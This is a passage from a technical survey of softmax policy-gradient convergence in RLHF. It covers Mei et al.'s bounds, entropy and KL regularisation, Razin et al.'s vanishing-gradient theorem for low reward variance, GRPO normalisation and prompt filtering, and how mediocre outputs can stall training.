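One might hope that a cleverer proof could remove $c$. Mei and colleagues rule this out for the Łojasiewicz inequality with three outputs whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. Let their probabilities be $2\varepsilon$, $1/2-2\varepsilon$ and $1/2$, with a small $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is $4+2\varepsilon$, so the gap is $1-2\varepsilon$. The gradient is

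$$\big(2\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2,\ -\varepsilon+4\varepsilon^2,\ -\varepsilon\big),$$

and its length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{6-24\varepsilon+32\varepsilon^2}$, which is at most $3\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ the policy misses 0.998 of reward while the gradient has a length of 0.0024. By making $\varepsilon$ smaller one can shrink the gradient as far as one likes and keep the gap near 1. Any valid inequality must therefore contain the probability of the best output, or something equally small.

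The same paper shows what this does to training. It uses rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and two starting policies that differ only in which of the two good outputs is more probable:

| Starting probabilities | Initial derivatives of the logits | Result with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042, 0.007, −0.050 | close to the optimal policy after 100 steps |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009, 0.038, −0.046 | more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best output |

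In the slow run, the logit of the second-best output initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one. The policy shifts towards the second-best output, and the probability of the best output falls below its starting value of 0.01. Once the second-best output dominates, expected reward is close to 0.9, so the best output has an advantage of only about 0.1, and the gradient of its logit is that advantage multiplied by its tiny probability. If only these two outputs remained and the best one had a probability of 0.002, it would need about 6,400 steps at this learning rate to reach a probability of one half.

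For three outputs, Mei and colleagues determine when the decline must be over. The probability of the best output can only rise once its ratio to the probability of the worst output reaches

$$\frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)},$$

which is 4 in this example. If the second-best reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold would be 44.5. A close runner-up can therefore prolong the decline, although picking it costs little reward.

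The upper bound is also loose in this run. From the good start, the probability of the best output rises throughout, so $c=0.05$ and the bound is $2{,}000/t$. After 100 steps the bound is still 20, although the gap can never exceed 1 and the policy is already close to the optimum.

### What entropy regularisation changes

Entropy regularisation adds $-\tau\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ to the expected reward, which favours policies that spread their probability. The temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect. The best policy is then $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$, and Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent approaches it at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step and so falls exponentially.

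The proof follows the distance between the logits and their target. Let $u$ be the vector $\tau\theta-r$ with its mean subtracted, which is zero exactly when the policy is $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$. One step of gradient ascent multiplies it by a matrix:

$$u_{t+1}=\Big(I-\tau\eta\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_t)-\pi_t\pi_t^\top\big)\Big)u_t .$$

If $\tau\eta\le1$, this multiplies the length of $u$ by at most $1-\tau\eta\min_y\pi_t(y)$. Because $u$ never grows, the logits stay within a finite range of one another and the smallest probability stays above some positive number throughout training. Without regularisation the argument fails, because the probabilities of all inferior outputs go to zero.

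Regularisation also gives a stronger lower bound on the gradient. The gradient's length is at least a multiple of the square root of the gap in the regularised objective, rather than of the gap itself. For a gap of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01. Mei and colleagues conclude that entropy helps even when the gradient is exact, so its benefit does not come only from exploration, the more common explanation.

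The faster rate leads to a different policy. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\tau=0.1$, the limit has probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001, and an expected reward of 0.973 instead of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 puts almost all the probability on the best output, but the worst output then has a limiting probability of about $10^{-39}$, and the guaranteed shrinkage per step near the limit is no larger than that. Mei and colleagues suggest using entropy until the best output is the most probable one, then switching it off. The bound on the first phase grows like $e^{1/\tau}$, and deciding when to switch requires knowing the reward gap $\Delta$.

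The KL penalty in RLHF is the same as entropy regularisation with $\tau=\lambda$ and with $\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ added to each reward. The contraction therefore also applies here, and its limit is the policy $p^\star$ from the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues study a different regulariser, a log barrier that adds the average log-probability over all actions. It prevents any probability from becoming very small and gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps, but that bound grows with the square of the number of actions.

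All these results use one logit per state and action. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, May 2026) extends the linear rate to linear softmax policies. The result covers continuous states and actions and assumes gradient flow with exact gradients. It also assumes that, for every policy, the expected future reward of each action is exactly linear in the features, up to a term that depends only on the state. For a single prompt, this means the reward itself is linear in the features up to a constant.

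A further assumption about the features requires, in its main version, that the actions scoring highest in any given direction of feature space together have probability zero under the reference distribution. The KL penalty then grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity. Since the regularised objective cannot get worse under gradient flow, the parameters stay in a bounded region. Without this assumption, the penalty can level off, as Chen and colleagues show with an example using piecewise-linear features on an interval, where it levels off at $\log3$.

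Language models have finitely many outputs up to a given length, so in any direction at least one output scores highest, and it has positive probability under a reference distribution that covers all outputs. This violates the theorem's assumption about the features, so the theorem would not cover language models even if their logits were linear. The theorem complements the result for the tabular case, where the KL penalty is always bounded and which needs a different proof.

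### Chains of decisions

The $5N^2/t$ bound holds for a single decision. Mei and colleagues also prove a $1/t$ rate for problems with many states, but the constant again contains the lowest probability that an optimal action ever reaches, now over all states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how bad this can be. They construct problems with at most three actions per state in which gradient ascent needs at least

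$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants whose values the paper does not state. The exponent is itself exponential in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. The theorem assumes a discount factor above 0.96 and a sufficiently large number of states. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and training starts equally often in every state, so neither sampling noise nor a poor start explains the slowness.

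The states form a chain, and the best action is always to continue along it. Continuing gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward close to 1 at the end. In most states the policy can instead stop for a reward of about 0.5. At the start of training, the policy has not yet learned to collect the final reward from states near the end, so stopping looks better and the probability of continuing falls in all earlier states. Once the policy has learned what to do in the later states, a third action, which usually stops but occasionally skips ahead, gains probability first. The probability of continuing recovers only after that, from a very low value.

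Each state therefore recovers only after the states ahead of it, and the delay slows its own recovery. Li and colleagues show that a state needs at least on the order of T^1.5 steps, where T is the number needed by the state two places further along the chain. Ignoring constants, if one state needs 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places before it need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The construction makes the first of these times long by including many identical copies of the states at the end of the chain, so that training visits each copy rarely.

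The same conflict can arise in text generation. A guess may earn partial credit while a derivation earns full credit only if all its later tokens are right. Early in training, the token that begins the derivation then has a negative advantage and loses probability. But the delays may not multiply as they do in the chain. Li and colleagues use states that the policy can reach by several routes, and they start training in all of them. In a token-level table, each prefix has only one history, and generation starts at the prompt. Their result therefore suggests that token-level tables could train slowly, but it does not prove a lower bound for RLHF. It also depends on the update rule, because the natural gradient has a bound that does not grow with the number of states.

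### The bounds at the size of a language model

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and outputs of only ten tokens, $N=32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$. The uniform-start bound $5N^2/t$ falls below 1 only after about $6\times10^{90}$ steps. Until then it gives no information, because the gap between rewards in $[0,1]$ can never exceed 1.

An upper bound this large could simply be a bad bound, so it is worth calculating the actual speed in a simple case. Suppose that one output has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. From a uniform start, the expected reward grows under gradient flow at the rate

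$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac{N}{N-1}\,V^2(1-V)^2,$$

which is the $\tfrac43V^2(1-V)^2$ of the earlier example when $N=4$. Starting at $V=1/N$, the policy needs a time of about $N$ to reach an expected reward of one half. The square in the bound is too pessimistic here, but $10^{45}$ is still hopeless. A token-level table is faster only by a factor of about the output length, which leaves $10^{44}$.

The tabular policy still learns slowly when every output is graded instead of only one being rewarded. Its expected reward grows at the rate $\sum_y\pi(y)^2A(y)^2$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average squared advantage is at most 1, so this rate is at most the probability of the most probable output. A larger learning rate speeds up training in proportion, but it would have to be extremely large to compensate when that probability is tiny.

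RLHF starts from a pretrained model rather than a uniform policy, but this makes the bound $5/(c^2t)$ informative only for short outputs that the model already produces fairly often. A pretrained model gives most strings of tokens a negligible probability, and the bound contains no $N$, so it depends on $c$, which can be no larger than the initial probability of the best output. If that output has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the output's probability is 0.107 and the bound is at best about $430/t$, which is informative after a few thousand steps. With 0.25 per token, the bound is at best about $5\times10^{12}/t$. With 0.8 per token and a length of 100 tokens, it is at best about $10^{20}/t$.

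Even this assumes that the probability of the best output never falls. As the run with three outputs shows, $c$ also depends on which other outputs have high probability and how close their rewards are to that of the best output. Mei and colleagues find no simple general expression for $c$. Training that starts from a model with a high average reward can still converge slowly if that reward comes from the second-best output.

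The bound improves somewhat if many outputs share the highest reward, as when a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. Mei and colleagues then replace the probability of the single best output in the Łojasiewicz inequality with the total probability of all the best outputs, divided by the square root of their number. If a million outputs are correct and their total probability never falls below 0.3, the bound is about $6\times10^{7}/t$. The division by the square root arises because the correct outputs share no parameters in the table.

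## Small reward variance makes the gradient vanish in any softmax language model

The convergence theorems for tabular policies bound the gradient from below, and their proofs require one free logit per output. An upper bound requires much weaker assumptions. Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever nearly all the outputs the policy generates for it receive about the same reward. The theorem holds for every general autoregressive policy, including actual language models.

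Reward variance here means the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the policy for one prompt. It differs from the variance of gradient estimates, which measures sampling noise.

### The bound and its proof

Write $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of the reward variance. For rewards between −1 and 1 and outputs of length $L$, the theorem reads

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\ \le\ 6L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

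The factor $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. At each prefix, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights form a matrix called the Jacobian. $\gamma(x)$ is the largest operator norm of this matrix over all prefixes that can follow the prompt.

The expected reward $V(x)$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If almost everything the policy produces has a reward of 0.2, the gradient is nearly zero, even if some output it never produces would have a reward of 1.

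In the proof, Razin and colleagues first write the gradient as an average of reward times score function. The score function of an output is a sum over its tokens of $J_l^\top(e_{y_l}-p_l)$, where $J_l$ is the Jacobian at the prefix before token $l$ and $p_l$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. They call an output an outlier if its reward differs from $V(x)$ by more than a chosen threshold $c$. They replace each outlier's reward with $V(x)$ and split the gradient into a part that uses these modified rewards and a correction that involves only the outliers.

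By Chebyshev's inequality, the outliers have total probability at most $\sigma^2/c^2$. Each outlier's reward changes by at most 2, and its score function has norm at most $2L\gamma$, so the correction is at most $4L\gamma\,\sigma^2/c^2$.

The proof bounds the rest by regrouping the sum by prefix. At each prefix, a token contributes its probability times the change it makes to the expected modified reward. All modified rewards lie within $c$ of $V(x)$, so this change is at most $2c$, and the $L$ positions together contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ makes the bounds on the two parts $4L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$ and $2L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$, which add up to the stated bound of $6L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$.

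### What softmax contributes and what the objective contributes

A shorter derivation, which is not in the paper, gives a bound that is linear in $\sigma$. For any next-token distribution $p$ and token $v$,

$$\|e_v-p\|^2=(1-p_v)^2+\sum_{u\ne v}p_u^2\ \le\ 2(1-p_v)^2\ \le\ 2.$$

An output's score function therefore has a length of at most $\sqrt2\,L\gamma$. Inserting this into the form of the gradient that uses the advantage $A$ gives

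$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[|A|\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|\big]\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\gamma\;\mathbb E|A|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\gamma\,\sigma .$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For $\sigma=0.001$, the factor $6\sigma^{2/3}$ in the theorem is 0.06, while $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ is 0.0014. The derivation does not need bounded rewards, so it also covers the KL penalty if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $r-\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

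The dependence on length also improves. The score functions of tokens at different positions are uncorrelated, because each averages to zero given its prefix, and the average of $\|e_v-p\|^2$ over tokens drawn from $p$ is at most 1. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole expectation then gives the bound $\sqrt L\,\gamma\,\sigma$. For an output of 10,000 tokens, the factor multiplying $\gamma\,\sigma$ is 100 instead of about 14,000.

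The $\sigma$ comes from the objective. Expected reward weights each output's reward by its current probability, and subtracting $V(x)$ from the reward leaves the advantage, whose root mean square is $\sigma$. This holds for any differentiable parameterisation whose probabilities always sum to one.

Softmax keeps the score function, the gradient of the log-probability, bounded. This gradient equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so it could be enormous for an unlikely output. Under softmax, the gradient of the probability contains the probability as a factor, which cancels the division. Suppose one output has reward 1 and probability one in a million, and all others have reward 0. With a table of logits, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the good output's logit is about one millionth. Under the direct parameterisation, the probability factor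 is absent and the derivative with respect to the output's probability is 1.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same softmax but avoids the problem because its objective is different. The gradient of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for a target output is minus its score function, not multiplied by the output's probability. If a target token has probability 0.001, the vector $e_v-p$ has a length of at least 0.999. The gradient usually becomes small only when the model already assigns the target a high probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with orthonormal inputs, maximising reward takes at least order $1/\sigma^2$ time to classify an example correctly, while supervised fine-tuning takes at most order $\log(1/\sigma)$.

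### Policies that are varied but always score the same

Researchers already knew that the softmax gradient vanishes near deterministic policies. The theorem includes this case, because if one output has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward variance is at most $4\varepsilon$. But the reward variance can also be small when the policy is far from deterministic. In the example from Mei and colleagues with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, the policy splits its probability almost evenly between the two outputs with reward 4. Here $\sigma$ is about 0.045 and the gradient has length 0.0024.

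Reward variance is often small when the task differs from the text a language model was trained on. Given a passage and a question, a pretrained model may continue the passage instead of answering. It can do so in thousands of ways, all of which receive a reward close to zero.

Razin and colleagues considered near-deterministic policies unlikely in language models, but a policy that starts out varied can become near-deterministic during training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and saw its entropy fall quickly, until the sampled outputs for some prompts were nearly identical.

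The theorem carries over to PPO with an extra term for the gap between the PPO gradient and $\nabla V(x)$. For a clipping range $\delta$, Razin and colleagues obtain

$$\|\nabla V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)\|\ \le\ 6L\gamma\Big(\sigma^{2/3}+\frac2\delta\,\mathrm{TV}\Big),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that generated the samples, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The guarantee weakens quickly as this distance grows from zero during a round. With $\delta=0.2$ and a distance of 0.05, the extra term is already 0.5.

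### Experiments with GPT-2 and T5

Razin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice using GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks for reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2 for the dialogue and film-review (IMDB) datasets and T5-base for the other five. Both models were small by 2023 standards. The reward was a learned sentiment classifier for the film reviews and a measure of overlap with a human-written text for the other datasets.

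They estimated each prompt's $\sigma$ from ten outputs of the pretrained model. In NarrativeQA (questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words), many prompts had a $\sigma$ near zero and a low average reward. The table shows average rewards on the training data and the correlation across prompts between the initial $\sigma$ and how far each prompt's average reward moved.

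| Dataset | Pretrained | After PPO | After supervised fine-tuning | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
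| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

PPO fell furthest behind supervised fine-tuning on NarrativeQA and ToTTo, and it was ahead on IWSLT, DailyDialog and IMDB. The correlations follow this pattern less clearly. CommonGen's is low although it is among the affected datasets, and IWSLT's is high although PPO did well there. On IMDB the two methods have the same correlation, because most prompts with a small $\sigma$ already had a high reward, so neither method had much to improve.

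The comparison also favours supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the human-written texts that most of the rewards are based on. PPO has to find good outputs by sampling, so poor exploration could explain its results just as well as small gradients can.

Razin and colleagues separated the two explanations using classification tasks with at most ten labels, where they could compute the exact gradient. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, a ResNet on photographs and a small BERT model on sentence similarity. In the first phase, each example had several correct labels, so the model learned to spread its probability over them. In the second phase, each example had one correct label with reward 1, and the others had reward −1. For a tenth of the examples, the correct label was not among those from the first phase, so the model gave almost all its probability to labels with reward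 −1.

Even with exact gradients, reward maximisation failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, although it did on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning quickly learned both kinds. The two methods had the same information, since the exact gradient uses the reward of every label. The result was similar when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, which supports the theorem's conclusion that the level of the reward does not matter. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient steps made the problem worse.

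### What helped and what did not

On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101 with the default settings, and the obvious remedies for a vanishing gradient all lowered it. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Higher sampling temperatures gave between 0.044 and 0.077, and entropy regularisation gave between 0.011 and 0.080. None of these changes improved the training reward on ToTTo or CommonGen either.

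A larger learning rate scales the updates for all prompts equally, so prompts with small gradients still contribute little by comparison. Adam has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A higher temperature or entropy regularisation can produce a larger gradient, but with so many possible outputs it will rarely point towards the few good ones. Mei and colleagues prove a linear convergence rate for entropy regularisation, but this doesn't help here because the rate depends on the smallest output probability, which is negligible for whole texts.

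Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward on NarrativeQA to 0.537. If fine-tuning works by increasing reward variance, a short phase should be enough, since the model only has to start producing some outputs that score better than others. Razin and colleagues found that using 1 per cent of the labelled prompts and 40 per cent of the usual training steps led to 96 per cent of the reward that PPO reached after the full phase. The short phase left the model with a noticeably lower reward than the full one, but it left far fewer prompts with $\sigma$ near zero, and PPO then closed most of the gap in reward.

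These results come from small models, and Razin and colleagues did not test rewards learned from human preferences. Larger models already trained to follow instructions are less likely to misunderstand a question, but their gradients can still vanish when a problem is so hard that every sampled solution is wrong.

### What dividing by the standard deviation can do

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can counteract the vanishing gradient, but how much this helps depends on why the variance is small. If half of the outputs score 0.50 and the other half 0.52, $\sigma$ is 0.01, and the division turns the advantages into −1 and 1. The gradient is then as large as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. But if the difference of 0.02 is only an error of the reward model, GRPO amplifies that error just as much.

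The division helps less when good outputs are rare. Suppose a program gives reward 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the policy answers correctly with probability $p$. Let $D$ be the average score function of correct outputs minus that of wrong outputs. The gradient of expected reward is then $p(1-p)D$. As Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show, dividing by the exact standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ leaves

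$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;D,$$

which is larger but still vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The formula also shows that a large variance does not guarantee a large gradient, because $D$ itself can be small.

Real groups are too small to benefit fully. If $k$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the expected update is $D$ multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is zero if all are correct or all are wrong. The fourth column of the table lists the factor multiplying $D$, averaged over $k$ for groups of 16. The last column follows from the formula $p^G+(1-p)^G$ in *Goldilocks RL*.

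| Probability of a correct answer | Gradient of expected reward | Divided by the exact $\sigma$ | GRPO with groups of 16 | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.037 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0039 | 98% |

For hard prompts, a group of 16 therefore increases the expected gradient by at most a factor of about four. Most groups contain no correct answer, so all their advantages are zero before the division, and rescaling leaves them at zero.

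### Leaving out the prompts that give no signal

Yu and colleagues remove such groups from training. Their method, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains 512, each with both correct and wrong answers among its 16. Without it, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the model improves, because the model answers more prompts correctly in all 16 attempts. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes they added in turn to their GRPO baseline, and it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. The gain might have been different had they added the changes in another order. The method needs more samples, but in their runs it reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer training steps.

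*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this filter for discarding hard prompts instead of finding a signal in them, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. GRPO without the filter has the same bias, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Filtering makes each batch more informative but does not shift weight from easy prompts to hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes shifting that weight by increasing the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts, but the method still requires at least one correct answer in the group.

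Filtering after sampling also wastes the computation spent on the discarded answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a second, smaller language model to predict the reward standard deviation from the question alone, then train the main model mostly on the questions with the highest predictions. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on more than three million mathematics problems, using five models with one to seven billion parameters. Both methods used the same number of processors. Their method reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64 per cent fewer steps, and for the largest model it raised accuracy at the end of training from 48.3 to 52.6 per cent. This is good evidence that reward variance helps identify the prompts a model can learn from, though it comes from mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1.

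### A policy that always gives up

A policy can also lose its reward variance because training removes it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, study models that may decline a task instead of guessing. Success earns 1, falling back on a safe alternative earns $c$ between 0 and 1, and an error earns 0. They prove that when one of the three outcomes has probability $p_o$,

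$$\|\nabla V\|\ \le\ 2HB\,(1-p_o),$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an output and $B$ bounds the gradient of every single logit. The policy does not have to repeat one text for this to apply, since it can decline in many different words.

For the proof, let $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_E$ be the average score functions of outputs that succeed, fall back and fail, and let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of these outcomes. Because probabilities sum to one, $p_Sg_S+p_Fg_F+p_Eg_E=0$. This identity eliminates $g_F$ from the gradient $p_Sg_S+c\,p_Fg_F$ and leaves

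$$\nabla V=(1-c)\,p_S\,g_S-c\,p_E\,g_E .$$

Each score function has a length of at most $2HB$, so the gradient is small if success and error are both rare.

Near such a policy, this is much stricter than the 2023 theorem. If all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the outputs fall back, $\sigma$ can be as large as about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the older bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ rather than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, that is 0.01 rather than $10^{-6}$. The middle step of the derivation above, which uses the average of $|A|$, also gives a bound of order $\varepsilon$.

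Arora and colleagues observed the effect in a maze where the safe square is much easier to reach than the goal. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, policies trained with GRPO and RLOO both ended up going there every time, although every maze had a solution. With RLOO, the same happened at every tested safe-square reward from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the policy stopped going there. Entropy bonuses did not help. The vanishing gradient explains why the policy cannot leave this state but not why it gets there, which only requires the safe square to give more reward at first than a typical attempt at the maze.

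Their solution keeps the softmax and changes the objective to

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E).$$

The gradient of $\log p_S$ is $g_S$, with no factor of $p_S$. As the policy approaches constant fallback, the gradient approaches $(1-c)g_S$, which does not vanish as long as $g_S$ does not. Arora and colleagues have to assume that $g_S$ does not vanish for a network, but for a softmax with three free logits they can calculate that its length tends to $\sqrt2$.

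After RLOO training on mathematics problems with a fallback reward of 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined every training problem. With the logarithmic objective, it solved 21 per cent and declined 58 per cent. In Minesweeper, with a fallback reward of 0.5, a four-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO neither won nor lost any games, whereas the logarithmic objective produced 77.4 per cent wins and 6.0 per cent losses.

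With the logarithm, raising the success rate on a prompt from 0.001 to 0.002 also counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so training puts far more weight on hard prompts than it would with expected reward. The guarantee covers only exact gradients. At a success rate of 0.001, 98 per cent of groups of 16 samples contain no success, and those groups give no information about $g_S$.

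## Linear softmax policies and the pull of mediocre outputs

In the maze experiment of Arora and colleagues, the policy settled on the safe square because going there initially earned more than a typical attempt at the goal. Whether training drifts towards a mediocre outcome like this depends on the rewards, the starting probabilities and what the outputs have in common. Linear softmax policies are simple enough to calculate by hand, yet they include this last factor, which tabular policies omit because their outputs share no parameters.

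### Training with frozen features

Training a linear softmax policy changes the parameters $\theta$ but not the feature vectors $\phi(y)$. The nearest equivalent in a language model is training only the last layer, which turns an internal vector into logits. The match is imperfect because a language model applies a softmax at every token, while the linear policy applies a single softmax over whole outputs.

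The linear policy can also approximate a network that trains all its weights, as long as they move very little. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)\approx\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)+\langle s(y),\theta-\theta_0\rangle,$$

where $s(y)$ is the score function at the start. To this accuracy the network is a linear softmax policy with its initial score functions as features and a fixed offset added to each logit.

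Shang and colleagues split the speed of a logit under gradient flow into the output's own contribution and that of all the others:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle .$$

The first term has the same sign as the output's advantage, but the sum can have either sign and can be larger than the first term.

A uniform starting policy over three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 has an expected reward of 0.533, so the outputs' advantages are 0.467, 0.067 and −0.533.

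| Output | Features | Logit speed | Log-probability speed | Both speeds with one-hot features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, reward 1 | (1, 0) | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.156 |
| Mediocre, reward 0.6 | (0, 1) | −0.084 | −0.047 | 0.022 |
| Bad, reward 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.040 | −0.003 | −0.178 |

The mediocre output's reward is slightly above average, so it becomes more probable with one-hot features, but with the features in the table it becomes less probable. Its own contribution is still 0.022, but its features have an inner product of 0.6 with those of the bad output, and lowering the bad output's logit adds −0.107. The same overlap reduces the best output's own contribution from 0.156 to 0.013. The bad output hardly loses any probability, although its reward is far below average.

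### How a mediocre output can hold the policy

With orthonormal features, each logit changes at rate $\pi(y)A(y)$, as in a tabular softmax policy. If a mediocre output is much more probable than the best one, its logit therefore grows faster, despite its smaller advantage. This happened in the slow run of Mei and colleagues.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem assumes orthonormal features, so it is a theorem about tabular policies. There is one best output, one mediocre output with a positive reward, and any number of bad outputs that share a reward of zero or less. The best output must start out very improbable, and the total initial probability of the bad outputs must be between 0.05 and 0.1 times the mediocre output's reward. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad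 outputs with a total of 4 to 8 per cent, so the mediocre output starts with about 92 per cent or more.

The proof tracks the probability of the best output, $\pi(y^\star)$. As long as the expected reward is clearly below the mediocre reward, probability moves from the bad outputs to the mediocre one, and $\pi(y^\star)$ falls too. By the time this decline can end, the policy is so concentrated on the mediocre output that the gradient has nearly vanished. Getting within a fixed distance of the best reward therefore takes at least a constant times $\pi_0(y^\star)^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy.

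The theorem compares this with training on a proxy reward that gives the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones. The policy then moves straight to the best output, in time at most a constant multiple of $\pi_0(y^\star)^{-1}$. Without the proxy, the time grows faster than this as $\pi_0(y^\star)$ shrinks, so the gap between the two times is unbounded. For any given initial policy, however, the delay is finite, because tabular policies always reach the best output eventually.

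These bounds are too loose to predict the delay in a particular case. Ignoring constants, their ratio is $\pi_0(y^\star)^{-1/13}$, which is only 10 when $\pi_0(y^\star)=10^{-13}$. With the paper's constants, rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the lower bound on the slow time exceeds the upper bound on the fast time only when $\pi_0(y^\star)$ is below about $10^{-78}$. A text of 100 tokens with a probability of one sixth per token is about that improbable, but training with either reward would take infeasibly long to reach it.

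The delay itself appears at much higher probabilities. In the slow run of Mei and colleagues, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best output. If the second-best reward is lowered from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the best output reaches a probability of one half after roughly 160 steps. The mediocre output can cause this delay without starting with a majority, since here it started at only 5 per cent. Shang and colleagues observed the same contrast in simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the delay grew as they made the best output less probable. Sampled gradients gave similar results.

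In the example from Mei and colleagues, training on the true rewards is slow because the reward variance collapses once the policy has concentrated on the second-best output. From the initial variance alone, one would expect training to be faster on the true rewards than on the altered ones, since the standard deviation of the reward starts at 0.19 with the true rewards and only 0.09 with the altered ones.

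### How similar features change the delay

Shang and colleagues then let the features of the best and the mediocre output overlap, while those of the bad outputs stay orthogonal to all the others. In one set of simulations, the best output started with probability 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5, and the rewards were 1, 0.8 and −1 as before. The feature vectors of the best and the mediocre output had lengths of 1.5 and 1, and only the angle between them varied. The initial speeds below follow from the formula for the logits.

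| Inner product of best and mediocre | Initial logit speed, best | Initial logit speed, mediocre | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 | longest stall at the mediocre output |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | stall at the mediocre output |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 | mild attraction, no stall |

When the inner product is negative, making the mediocre output more likely makes the best one less likely. The paper proves a longer minimum delay for this case and gives conditions under which the policy's reward never exceeds that of the mediocre output, although some parameters would give the best output a probability close to one.

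The conclusion about altered rewards can reverse when the feature vectors of the mediocre and best outputs have a positive inner product. If the inner product lies between the squared length of the mediocre output's vector and that of the best output's, training on the true reward reaches the best output in time at most of order $1/\pi_0(y^\star)$. If it is also large enough, giving the mediocre output a low reward prevents the policy from ever getting close to the best reward, because lowering the mediocre output's probability also lowers the best output's.

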